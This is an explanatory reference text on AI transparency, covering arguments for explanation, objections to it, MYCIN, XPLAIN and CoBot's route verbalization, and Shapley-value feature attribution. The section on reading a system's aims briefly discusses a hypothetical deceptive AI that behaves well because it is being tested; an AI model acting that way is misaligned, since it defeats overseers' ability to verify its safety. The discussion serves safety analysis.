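Some corrections also have to be made before anyone has time to ask for an explanation. A person who sees a drone heading for a window needs a way to stop it, and can find out why it was heading there afterwards. So explanation isn't necessary for correction in general, but it helps people repair systems between failures and may be indispensable for errors that leave no other trace. How much ordinary users can repair themselves depends on the system. The owner of a service robot might correct its map herself, but a bank's customer can't retrain the bank's model.

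### Knowing when to rely on a system

Dietterich gave four reasons for wanting transparency: trust, effective interaction between people and machines, collaboration between machines, and software engineering. The last two have little to do with explaining decisions to users. Machines that work together need models of each other's knowledge, abilities, preferences and costs, and software engineers need tools for training, testing and debugging.

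The other two reasons concern users. People will rely on AI in self-driving cars, surgical robots, power grids and weapons. To do so safely, they must understand what a system does and doesn't know, what it can and can't do, and when they shouldn't trust it. They must also be able to predict its behaviour, including when it will stop to ask for clarification. Without this understanding, people will depend on the system at the wrong moments, which makes it dangerous even if it rarely fails.

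MIRI's article mentions the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear interface. The crew had trouble understanding what the system displayed, so a clearer screen might have helped them more than an explanation of how the system had arrived at its output.

The same is true of much of what Dietterich wanted users to know. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know that it drives badly in snow, which she could learn from a manual, a warning light or the car's record in winter. An explanation of why it changed lanes a minute ago wouldn't tell her. She needs a global account of the car's limits, and she could build one from explanations of single decisions only slowly, if she collected enough of them and generalised correctly.

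Dietterich described what he called the "explanation paradox". In the 1980s, customers buying expert systems (programs that applied rules taken from human specialists) insisted on an "Explanation Facility", but according to Dietterich, no one ever used it. People were surprisingly willing to trust a system after a little experience with it. He wondered whether they assumed that it worked from broad principles when it had really memorised thousands of cases.

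Explanations are a weaker remedy for misplaced trust if people don't read them. But if people trust systems too easily, the underlying problem also looks worse, because they need something to show them when to stop trusting. Dietterich therefore put two question marks after "user satisfaction" in his list of ways to judge an explanation. His other measures were whether users act appropriately on the explanation, know when not to trust the system, and can predict what it will do and when it will ask for help.

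Some systems may also have no short explanation. Dietterich pointed out that a deep network may combine very many local generalisations, and that some mathematical theorems may have no short proof. Any explanation of such a system short enough for a busy person to follow has to leave things out, possibly including the condition under which the system fails.

Of the five arguments, this one is the most clearly about users, who need accurate expectations. Explanations are one way to set those expectations, and researchers need experiments with people to find out whether explanations do it well.

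### Reading a system's aims

Testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes a hypothetical deceptive system that appears harmless until people let it act. Such a system would violate this assumption, so people would have to inspect it to learn its aims.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion without supposing that the system deceives anyone. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have listed the right move for every position, because there are too many positions and they were not champions themselves. They could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to be confident that those moves would tend to lead towards a win.

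People face the same problem, with much more at stake, when a system acts across many fields, including in situations its designers never imagined. They cannot check its behaviour in every situation, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that people would have to verify what it was trying to do. Inspecting its design might show that it was searching for solutions people would consider ethical, even if nobody could predict which solution it would find.

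If its premises are true, this argument comes closest to showing that some form of transparency is necessary. The 3/n calculation is useless for a system that behaves well *because* it is being tested, since no number of clean trials would show what it would do afterwards. People would have to find out its aims in some other way, or never give it the power to do serious harm.

But in 2015 this argument was about systems that did not yet exist. It also supports having specialists inspect such systems rather than having the systems explain themselves to users, who could not trust the explanations.

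Later work on extreme risks continued to group explanation with inspection. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction, and "transparency and explainability" was Direction 1. They placed it under comprehension, which their scheme puts before instruction and control. They declined to say which directions mattered most, so the numbering is not a ranking. They also warned that none of the 29 was guaranteed to help, particularly if people deployed the results carelessly or too early.

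### Someone to answer for the decision

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also made an argument about accountability, using a bank as an example. A rejected mortgage applicant sues the bank, alleging that its algorithm discriminates by race. The bank replies that this is impossible, because it never tells the algorithm anyone's race. Yet its approval rate for black applicants has been falling. When someone submits ten genuine applications that human judges consider equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

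Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that when algorithms take over work with social consequences, they should meet the standards that society sets for people who do that work. One of these is that others can find out how a decision was made and who is responsible for it. They concluded that such algorithms should be "transparent to inspection". If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be almost impossible to discover why it made a decision. If it is a decision tree, which works through a series of simple questions, an auditor may find that it uses past addresses to mark down people from poor areas.

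In their own example, the ten applications reveal the discrimination without anyone looking inside the system. On that evidence, a court could order the bank to stop, and a legislature could make banks liable for such a pattern whatever its cause. The auditor's discovery matters most for fixing the problem. The bank had already tried the obvious remedy of withholding race, but it failed because addresses carried some of the same information.

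Transparency may do even less to settle who takes the blame. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried that officials would use AI systems to avoid blame, as they already use procedures. Giving an official the power to override the system may not help. If she overrides it and is wrong, people will blame her, but if she goes along with it, she can blame the machine. This gives her an incentive to go along with the system whether or not anyone can see how it works.

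More recent work on transparency has made the same point about companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) warns that transparency "does not equate to responsibility" and that some organisations may use it to avoid further scrutiny. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), on large language models, adds that transparency can shift the burden onto users. For example, a bank can send a rejected applicant three pages of feature scores, say it has told her everything, and leave her to find the error. If she lacks the training to interpret the scores, they may give her only a false sense of power.

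Evidence about a group cannot show whether a bank refused one applicant because of a mistake in her file. A loan officer could review her application again and perhaps reverse the decision, but she still would not know what had gone wrong. If people are entitled to know why an institution turned them down, an explanation is necessary by definition. But this entitlement concerns what institutions owe individuals, and an unsafe system could still satisfy it. Inspection by auditors and clear liability rules seem to matter more for accountability in the wider sense.

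### Medicines without a known mechanism

The most familiar objection is that people accept medicines because they work, so they should accept a diagnostic system on the same terms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Regulators approve new drugs mainly on evidence from trials.

Explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and easy to understand, but a series of trials showed it was false. Most drugs that enter development also fail, although researchers usually have a good account of why they ought to work. When knowledge of a field is this incomplete, careful trials are often more reliable than explanations.

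The objection matters because more interpretable systems may be less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, reports that several authors expect this trade-off in medicine and have called a preference for interpretable systems a possible "lethal prejudice". If a simpler model misses more tumours, some patients will die as a result.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. This is a fair practical point, since a system can't help patients if clinicians ignore it. But the reason would disappear if clinicians became comfortable with black boxes.

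A better reply is that trials prove less than the objection implies. By the 3/n rule, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above one in a thousand. Regulators accept this uncertainty because they weigh the risk against the harm the disease does, and because doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. The comparison therefore supports using an opaque system where occasional errors are tolerable and someone keeps count of them, but not putting one in charge of a power grid.

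A model can be accurate on past records and still be a dangerous guide to treatment, like the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Critics of explanation can rightly answer that hospitals should test a system on the exact task they mean to give it, but such a test may expose patients to errors that inspection could have found beforehand.

The comparison with drug trials is weakest against the argument about hidden aims. If an AI system could behave differently because it was in a trial, which a pill cannot do, even the best trial would not show whether the system was safe.

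### When transparency does harm

Another objection is that openness can make things worse. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, agreed that transparency is often beneficial but denied that it is good in itself. He listed eight purposes it can serve. Six, including debugging, auditing, safety testing and letting people challenge decisions, broadly benefit society as long as the explanations are faithful. The other two are keeping users comfortable enough to continue using a system and steering them towards an action such as a purchase. In those cases the user receives the explanation, but the company that deploys the system benefits.

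Weller illustrated the danger with a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. 60% of people let them in when they gave no reason, and 94% did when they said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researchers said "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing. A company could likewise reassure its users with explanations that contain no information. Letting someone make a few photocopies is a small favour, though, and people may listen more carefully when their own money or health is at stake. Weller also warned, more convincingly, that even a faithful explanation may be one that the company picked from many because it suits the company best.

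Openness can also help people cheat. If everyone can see all the details of a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, some people will learn to game it. How much this matters depends on what the system measures. A loan applicant cannot change her age, and if she pays her bills on time to improve her score, the bank gets what it wanted. Gaming does harm when people can easily change something that is only a proxy for what the institution cares about. Even then, the institution could show the details to an auditor without making them public.

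Weller gives an example from road traffic in which accurate information can slow everybody down. Six drivers travel from one town to another, three on each of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where the delay is 10 times the number of cars, and a wide road, where the delay is 50 plus the number of cars. Each driver's total delay is therefore (10 × 3) + (50 + 3) = 83.

Now the drivers learn of a link road that lets them use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Its delay is 10 plus the number of cars on it. The first driver to switch cuts her delay to 81, so others follow until two drivers are on each original route and two are on the new one. Each narrow road then carries four cars, and everyone's delay is at least 10 × 4 + 50 + 2 = 92. All the drivers are worse off than before they learned of the link road, even though each acted sensibly on true information.

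This disproves the idea that more information always helps. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because the drivers learned a fact about the roads, not the reason for a machine's decision. A closer parallel would be an explanation that led thousands of applicants or drivers to respond in the same way at once.

The objection most relevant to safety is about self-driving cars. Weller suggested that society might rely on safety tests, as it does for aircraft autopilots, and accept cars that nobody fully understands if accidents are extremely rare. Engineers might save more lives by making the cars safer than by trying to understand them completely. He asked whether full transparency with many deaths a year is preferable to much less transparency with far fewer deaths.

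Put that way, the choice is easy, but somebody first has to establish that there will be far fewer deaths. Before many of the cars are on the road, the evidence comes from tests, which have the limits that Butler and Finelli described. Afterwards, it comes partly from accidents. Littlewood and Strigini thought that where nobody can demonstrate the required level of safety in advance, people might set a less demanding one for a system's early life, and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. Inspection could inform that decision better by showing engineers some of the ways a car might fail before it does.

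## How did systems built on explicit rules and plans explain themselves?

Systems built on explicit rules and plans recorded their steps and translated them into English when somebody asked. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, did this with chains of rules. In 2016, Veloso's group did it with a robot's route through an office building. Both systems could describe fairly accurately what they had done, but were much worse at explaining why it was sensible.

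### Asking MYCIN "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to help doctors identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and choose a drug. It was an expert system, so its medical knowledge consisted largely of rules from specialists. Under one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. *Details of the Consultation System* explains that certainty factors run from −1 to +1. They let a rule support a conclusion without proving it.

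MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could achieve the goal and checked their conditions. If it had not yet been determined whether a condition held, determining that became a new goal, often with rules of its own. When MYCIN had no rules for a goal, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, follows a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by the rule it is trying to use, Rule 037. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). Given those findings, if the patient caught the infection outside hospital, the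 rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN moves one step up the chain. It needs the category to work out the organism's identity, and Rule 003 connects the two:

caught in hospital? → Rule 037 → category → Rule 003 → identity

HOW works in the other direction. The doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, and it cites Rule 027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). She then asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative. MYCIN responds "You said so" and gives the number of the question she had answered.

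Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had *not* reached a conclusion, which is the kind of question Miller found people ask most. MYCIN looked for the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported why they had not done so. If a doctor asked how it had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, it could show how the evidence had added up. In one example, the doctor's opinion gave a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised it to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74.

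Two design choices made these answers possible. MYCIN kept a "history tree" of every goal it had pursued, every rule it had tried and why any rule had failed. The specialists' rules were also all built from the same set of only 60 parts, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate a new rule into English as soon as someone added it.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful in a way that few later methods can match, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it had used to reach its conclusion. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasted this approach with "canned text", which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of a program. If the programmer changes the code but forgets to change the text, the explanation becomes false.

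MYCIN had this problem to some degree. Its programmers had written their own knowledge of how it selected and tried rules into the explanation routines, which did not read the code that performed those steps. If someone had changed how MYCIN selected rules without updating the routines, some explanations could have become wrong.

### The reasons behind the rules

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes Clancey's attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected to build a teaching program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's existing explanations, and was surprised by how little they helped students. When a student asked WHY, MYCIN could only show which rule needed the fact in question and what that rule concluded. It could not explain why the rule was true.

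One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. MYCIN could apply the rule without the reason, and so could a doctor in ordinary cases. But suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection and no other drug is available. A doctor who knows that the danger is to the child's teeth will probably prescribe tetracycline, but with only the rule, she couldn't tell whether the drug would save him or poison him.

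Clancey found other gaps:

- **The order of the questions.** MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when someone had entered the rules. So the true answer to "why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" might be that one rule was older.
- **The purpose of a condition.** One rule requires a patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age has no medical role there. It only saves MYCIN from asking about alcoholism in children.
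- **The meaning of the numbers.** In rules about causes, a certainty factor usually mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. A doctor who read 0.8 as a probability would misunderstand it, even though MYCIN had displayed exactly the number it used.

The last of these is the most worrying for safety because nothing in the explanation would alert the doctor to her mistake. An explanation can faithfully reproduce a system's reasoning and still mislead people about what that reasoning means.

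The missing reasons were sometimes hard to collect. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally thought through. A reason can also be memorable but false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited that explanation, although the sign itself is useful.

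Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by connecting each one to the usual course of an infection. An organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For a rule that links alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program explained that an alcoholic patient may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and is also less able to fight infection. This is much closer to what a student wants, but it relies on medical knowledge that Clancey added to justify the rules, which MYCIN had not used to reach a diagnosis.

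### XPLAIN: writing down the reasons first

Swartout's solution was to record the reasons before the program existed. He worked on a program at MIT that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In informal trials in 1979, he asked medical students and junior doctors to use the program and say aloud any questions they had. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing a dose. The program could not have answered, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

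The program could describe its own code, but these descriptions were often unhelpful. If a doctor asked why it was requesting a patient's blood calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Other explanations included bookkeeping that a doctor would do without thinking, such as adding a condition to an internal list of reasons. Swartout compared the program to someone who follows a cake recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

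His new system, XPLAIN, wrote much of the digitalis program automatically and recorded how it did so. It started from two collections of knowledge, one of which contained medical facts about causes. For example, low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a deadly disturbance of the heartbeat. Too much digitalis can do the same.

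The other collection contained general principles of treatment. One of them, slightly simplified, was:

If a finding can cause a danger that more of the drug can also cause, the dose should be reduced when that finding is present.

XPLAIN searched the medical facts for anything that fitted F and D. It found low potassium and high calcium, wrote a check for each into the program, and recorded which principle and facts had produced each check. When a doctor later asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN used this record to reply that it was trying to anticipate digitalis poisoning. It described how low potassium and the drug could both lead to fibrillation, and said that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If she asked about calcium next, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

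This is a justification, but it avoids the problem of the bank that gives a respectable reason and acts on a different one, because XPLAIN gives the doctor the same reason it used to write the code. However, its printed answers do not explain how much to reduce the dose, although the older program multiplied the dose by 0.75 for high calcium. Somebody also had to supply the facts and principles, which is practical for one drug but would take an enormous amount of work for all of medicine.

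### What doctors wanted and what people used

MYCIN's developers thought that doctors would refuse advice they could not question. Teach and Shortliffe tested this in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey of 146 doctors. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in 1980. The other 61 were among 149 doctors connected with Stanford's medical school whom the researchers had contacted separately. The doctors rated how much they agreed that a computer adviser should do each of 15 things, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

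| A computer adviser should… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

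Explanation came first in the table, but the survey doesn't show that the doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Its question about accuracy was whether a program should *never* be wrong. Doctors know that their colleagues sometimes make mistakes, so they may have rejected perfection as an unreasonable standard and still have wanted a very accurate program. Nobody in the survey had to choose between an accurate program and one that explained itself, so Teach and Shortliffe go further than their data when they say that physicians will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate.

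*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which 20 practising auditors evaluated an expert system's output. It compared three types of explanation: a trace of the system's steps, a justification of its reasoning, and an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's conclusion, drawn from their own programs, that people want the reason behind a rule more than a list of rules.

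But the experiment measured acceptance, which is only desirable if the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive justification for bad advice could also do the most damage in those fields. The experiment included only 20 auditors, so it is weak evidence about other professions.

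Dietterich describes an explanation paradox in which buyers demanded explanation facilities and then never used them, which suggests that the demand may have been misleading. His slides give no figures for this, and MYCIN can't be used to test the claim because it never went into routine clinical use. "Never" is probably too strong, at least in the laboratory, where several researchers have seen people use explanations.

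In Mao and Benbasat (2000), *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, people thought aloud while working with a financial analysis program. They asked for explanations when they had trouble understanding something that looked anomalous. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) found that people used explanations more when they had to solve a problem together with the system, and that those who used more explanations solved problems better. This does not prove that the explanations helped, since people who are good at a task may also be more curious about it.

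Convenience also seems to affect whether people use explanations. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones people had to request, and concluded that even having to press a single key may affect whether someone looks. If so, some of the facilities in Dietterich's story may have gone unused because they were inconvenient.

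These findings help explain the paradox. A buyer may reasonably insist on an explanation facility that she expects to need in one case out of fifty, and a vendor who watched her work for a day might never see her use it. But if people ask for an explanation only when something looks odd, explanations will mainly help them with errors they already suspect. A doctor who finds MYCIN's advice plausible has no obvious reason to type WHY, even if the advice is wrong.

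### How CoBot described a journey

The project that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015 applied the same basic approach to robots. Veloso's CoBots carried objects and guided visitors around buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (Kumar, 2016), they had travelled more than 1,000 km by 2016, much of it out of their developers' sight. Someone who met a robot outside her office could not tell how it had got there. Its logs recorded the journey, but as distances, speeds and map coordinates.

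*Verbalization*, a 2016 paper by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, gave the robot a way to turn this information into sentences. Kumar's profile lists the paper among the grant's publications, but the paper's acknowledgements credit the US Department of Defense, so the grant was probably not the only funding for the work.

The method needs a map and a route. The map is a set of points joined by straight lines. Each point has a position, a building and a floor, and each line has a distance and a travel time. People have labelled the points with names such as "Office 3201" or "Kitchen 71". A route consists of a starting point, a finishing point and the turns between them.

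Different people want different accounts of the same route. A researcher may want every turn, and a visitor may only want to know how long the trip took. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore let people adjust three settings, which together make up what they call the verbalization space:

| Setting | What it controls | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; named places |
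| Locality | The part of the route | All of it; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | One overall statement; a statement for each floor; a statement for each stretch |

The robot then produces its account in six steps:

1. It picks the vocabulary that matches the abstraction setting.
2. It labels the points on the route with information from the map.
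3. It discards any part of the route outside the chosen locality.
4. It divides what is left into segments, with more segments for a more detailed account.
5. It fills in a sentence template for each segment, such as "I went through the [corridor]".
6. It joins the sentences together.

Rosenthal and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot's journey from a third-floor office to a seventh-floor one. For a researcher who wants named places, the whole route and full detail, the method divides the journey into seven segments. The robot reports that it started at office 3201, went along the 3200 corridor, took the elevator to the seventh floor, crossed a bridge, passed the kitchen, went along the 7400 corridor and arrived at office 7416.

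When someone who walked with the robot only wants to know how far they went on the seventh floor, the method discards the third-floor part of the route, treats the rest as one segment, and adds up its distances and times. It then generates the sentence "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

The settings allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 accounts of any route. Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 for each of 24 random routes, 864 in total. The most detailed accounts averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary. Those with one statement per floor averaged 14 to 21 words, and the overall statements 10 to 18. These last two kinds were similar in length partly because they are identical when the robot stays on one floor, as it did on half the routes.

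This test showed that the settings change the text as intended. It involved no listeners, so it provides no evidence that people understood the robot better, trusted it more appropriately or corrected it more successfully. Veloso had promised greater understanding and safety in the proposal, and counting words cannot measure either.

### Did the robot answer "why"?

The CoBot accounts of 2016 were mostly descriptions rather than explanations, as this reference uses the terms. Selvaraj (2017) draws the same distinction in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*: "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and it becomes an explanation when the robot adds that this was the shortest path.

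In a presentation on the project, Veloso (2017) listed questions people have for the robots. Some are about facts, such as which path the robot took and how long it needed. Another is "Why are you late?", which a robot could not answer just by listing every corridor it had passed through. The published templates for named places cover starting, passing, taking the elevator and arriving, but none gives a cause. Rosenthal and colleagues also did not yet distinguish between a robot's planned route and the one it travelled. An account based on the plan would leave out, for example, a crowd that blocked the corridor for ten minutes.

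The robot's records could probably have supported better answers. The map stores a travel time for every stretch, so a program could total the times for the chosen route and an alternative, and report that using the other bridge would have taken, say, 40 seconds longer. It could also compare the planned and actual times for each stretch to find where a delay occurred, but it could find the cause only if the robot had also recorded what its sensors detected there. Kim Baraka's work on expressive lights, another part of Veloso's project, came closer to giving causes, because the lights could show, for example, that the robot was blocked.

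People also needed a way to ask in their own words for the kind of account they wanted, since few visitors will know what "specificity" means. For *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* (2016), Vittorio Perera and colleagues studied how people phrase these requests and used the results to train a language model that matches a request to a point in the verbalization space. If someone asks for more detail, the robot moves to a more detailed setting and describes the route again.

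This puts a trained model between the person and the robot's records, but the risk is fairly low. If the model misunderstands a request, the person may get an account that is too long or covers the wrong floor. The sentences still come from the templates and the route, so the mistake is usually obvious and they can ask again.

Veloso also wanted people to be able to correct the robot in ordinary language, for example by telling it to take another route next time. This part of her proposal was the most relevant to safety but the least developed, since in 2016 it was still a plan. *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, a later paper by Zhu, Perera, Veloso and colleagues, extended verbalization to a humanoid robot's account of its work in a kitchen.

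### How much carries over to a neural network?

MYCIN and CoBot could explain themselves because people had already done the hardest part, which was to give each step a name that a person would recognise. Specialists had supplied MYCIN's rules about stains, shapes and oxygen, and someone had marked the kitchen on CoBot's map. The explanation program only had to find the right steps and put them into sentences.

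A neural network's decision is hard to explain even with a complete record of its computation. A bank could accurately log every multiplication its credit-scoring network performs for one applicant, but no template could turn those millions of lines into useful English, because nobody designed the steps to represent anything.

XPLAIN's approach works even less well for neural networks. Swartout could record the reason for checking potassium because doctors knew it, but no one ever had a reason for a particular number in a neural network, except that it helped the network fit the data. Some of MYCIN's rules had a similar problem, since the physicians who followed them often could not say why they were correct. But a researcher could at least look for the reason in a medical textbook.

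The approach carries over best to systems that combine trained and designed parts. A delivery robot might use a neural network to recognise doors and an ordinary program to plan its route. The planner's records can still explain the route, but not how the network recognised the doors. If the network mistook a cupboard for an office, the robot would wrongly report that it had gone to the office, because its records would contain the same mistake.

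Veloso's project ran into this limit within about a year. Labelling maps by hand was too slow for large or changing environments, so Selvaraj trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor CoBot had reached when it left the elevator. The network made no mistakes on newly collected test images, but the robot's account of its journey now depended on a judgement that no one could read from the log.

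To explain that judgement, Selvaraj had to add two steps. One method estimated which regions of the image had most influenced the network. A separate network then identified the objects in those regions, so that the robot could give them as reasons for its conclusion about which floor it was on. The first step could highlight the wrong region, and the second could misidentify what was there. MYCIN's explanations had come from the rules that produced its conclusions, while this post-hoc explanation came from two additional estimates of what a network had done. It was an early sign that the project's original method would not be enough for robots that learned more of their behaviour.

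More recent work has also replaced the templates. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, a system that uses a large language model to narrate a robot's experience from several types of sensor data recorded at different rates. RONAR outperformed earlier methods, and its narrations helped people get robots working again more efficiently after a failure. The second result is more useful than a word count because it concerns what people did with the explanations.

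RONAR also avoids the need to write a template for every kind of event, which would be impractical for a robot that does many different jobs. But its sentences are less closely tied to the record. A language model can convincingly describe a crowd that was never there, which CoBot's templates could not do, though they could omit a real one. Someone who relies on RONAR's account to repair a robot may therefore still need to check the log.

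## How could one prediction of a trained model be explained?

A person can explain a single prediction by changing the model's inputs and watching how the output changes. This doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works on any model that accepts queries, even one whose internals a company keeps secret. Two researchers in Slovenia published such a method in 2010. LIME, which became one of the best-known methods, appeared in February 2016, seven months after the Future of Life Institute announced its grants.

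These methods are called feature attribution because they score each input's contribution to a prediction. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, because there are several reasonable ways to define "contribution".

### Removing one input at a time

Suppose a bank's model looks at three facts about an applicant, each of which is 1 (yes) or 0 (no): whether she has a steady job (a), a clean payment record (b) and a home of her own (c). Its score is

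f(a, b, c) = 2ab + c

The job and the record earn two points together, but neither earns anything alone. Owning a home earns one point by itself. An applicant who has all three gets a score of 3. Someone who wants to explain her score can't see the formula, but can run the model on any combination of the three. They also need a baseline to compare her with, which here is an applicant who has none of the three and scores 0.

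The simplest method removes one input and measures the drop:

rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here x is the applicant's full set of inputs, i is one of those inputs, and "x without i" means x with input i set to its baseline value. Without the job, her score falls from 3 to 1, so the job gets 2. The payment record also gets 2, and the home gets 1.

These scores add up to 5, although she has only 3 points. Each score correctly measures how many points she would lose if she lacked only that one thing. But the job and the record share a single bonus, and removal credits the whole bonus to each.

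Removal can also give too little credit. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of "1 OR 1", which is 1 if either number is 1. Hiding either number alone leaves the answer at 1, so removal scores both at zero, even though together they produce the answer. The same problem would arise if a bank accepted either savings or a guarantor and an applicant had both.

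### Dividing the credit

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's solution was to consider every subset of the inputs. They took their rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had shown in 1953 how players who earn something together could divide it. The inputs are the players, and they divide the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction for the baseline. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

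where n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over all such sets, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. In the bank example, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S, and the first is a weight.

The weights are easier to understand as an average over orders. Starting from the baseline applicant, we switch on the three facts one at a time and note what each adds. The job adds 2 points if the payment record is already on and nothing if it isn't. It comes after the record in three of the six possible orders, so it adds 1 on average. The record also adds 1 on average, and the home always adds 1. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 3.

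Štrumbelj and Kononenko also derived the rule by calculating what each group of inputs adds beyond the effects of the smaller groups within it, then dividing that amount equally among the group's members. The job and the record have no effect separately and a joint effect of 2, so each gets 1. The method also solves the problem with "1 OR 1". When both numbers are hidden, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the answer is 1 is 3/4. Revealing them raises the chance to 1, and each number gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

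Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties at once:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two.

These requirements are sensible for dividing credit among features, but a Shapley value doesn't predict how much the score would change if a feature changed. For example, the applicant's job has a Shapley value of 1, though losing it would lower her score by 2 points.

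The main practical difficulty is that the number of subsets doubles with each extra input. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the values by sampling instead. Their program picks a random order of the inputs and a random second case. It gives the second case the applicant's values for every input before i in the order, then runs the model with and without her value for i. The average difference between the two predictions approaches the Shapley value over many repetitions. Even in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per input put 99% of the scores within 0.01 of the true value, however many inputs there are. In their tests,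 about a thousand were enough for a reasonably small error. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but some took over an hour for a dataset with 279 inputs.

They also let one model overfit random data, and the explanations showed the false patterns it had learned. Someone looking for faults needs to see such patterns, and an explanation that showed only sensible reasons would have hidden them. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013) extended the method to models that predict quantities rather than categories.

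### Fitting a simple model around one case

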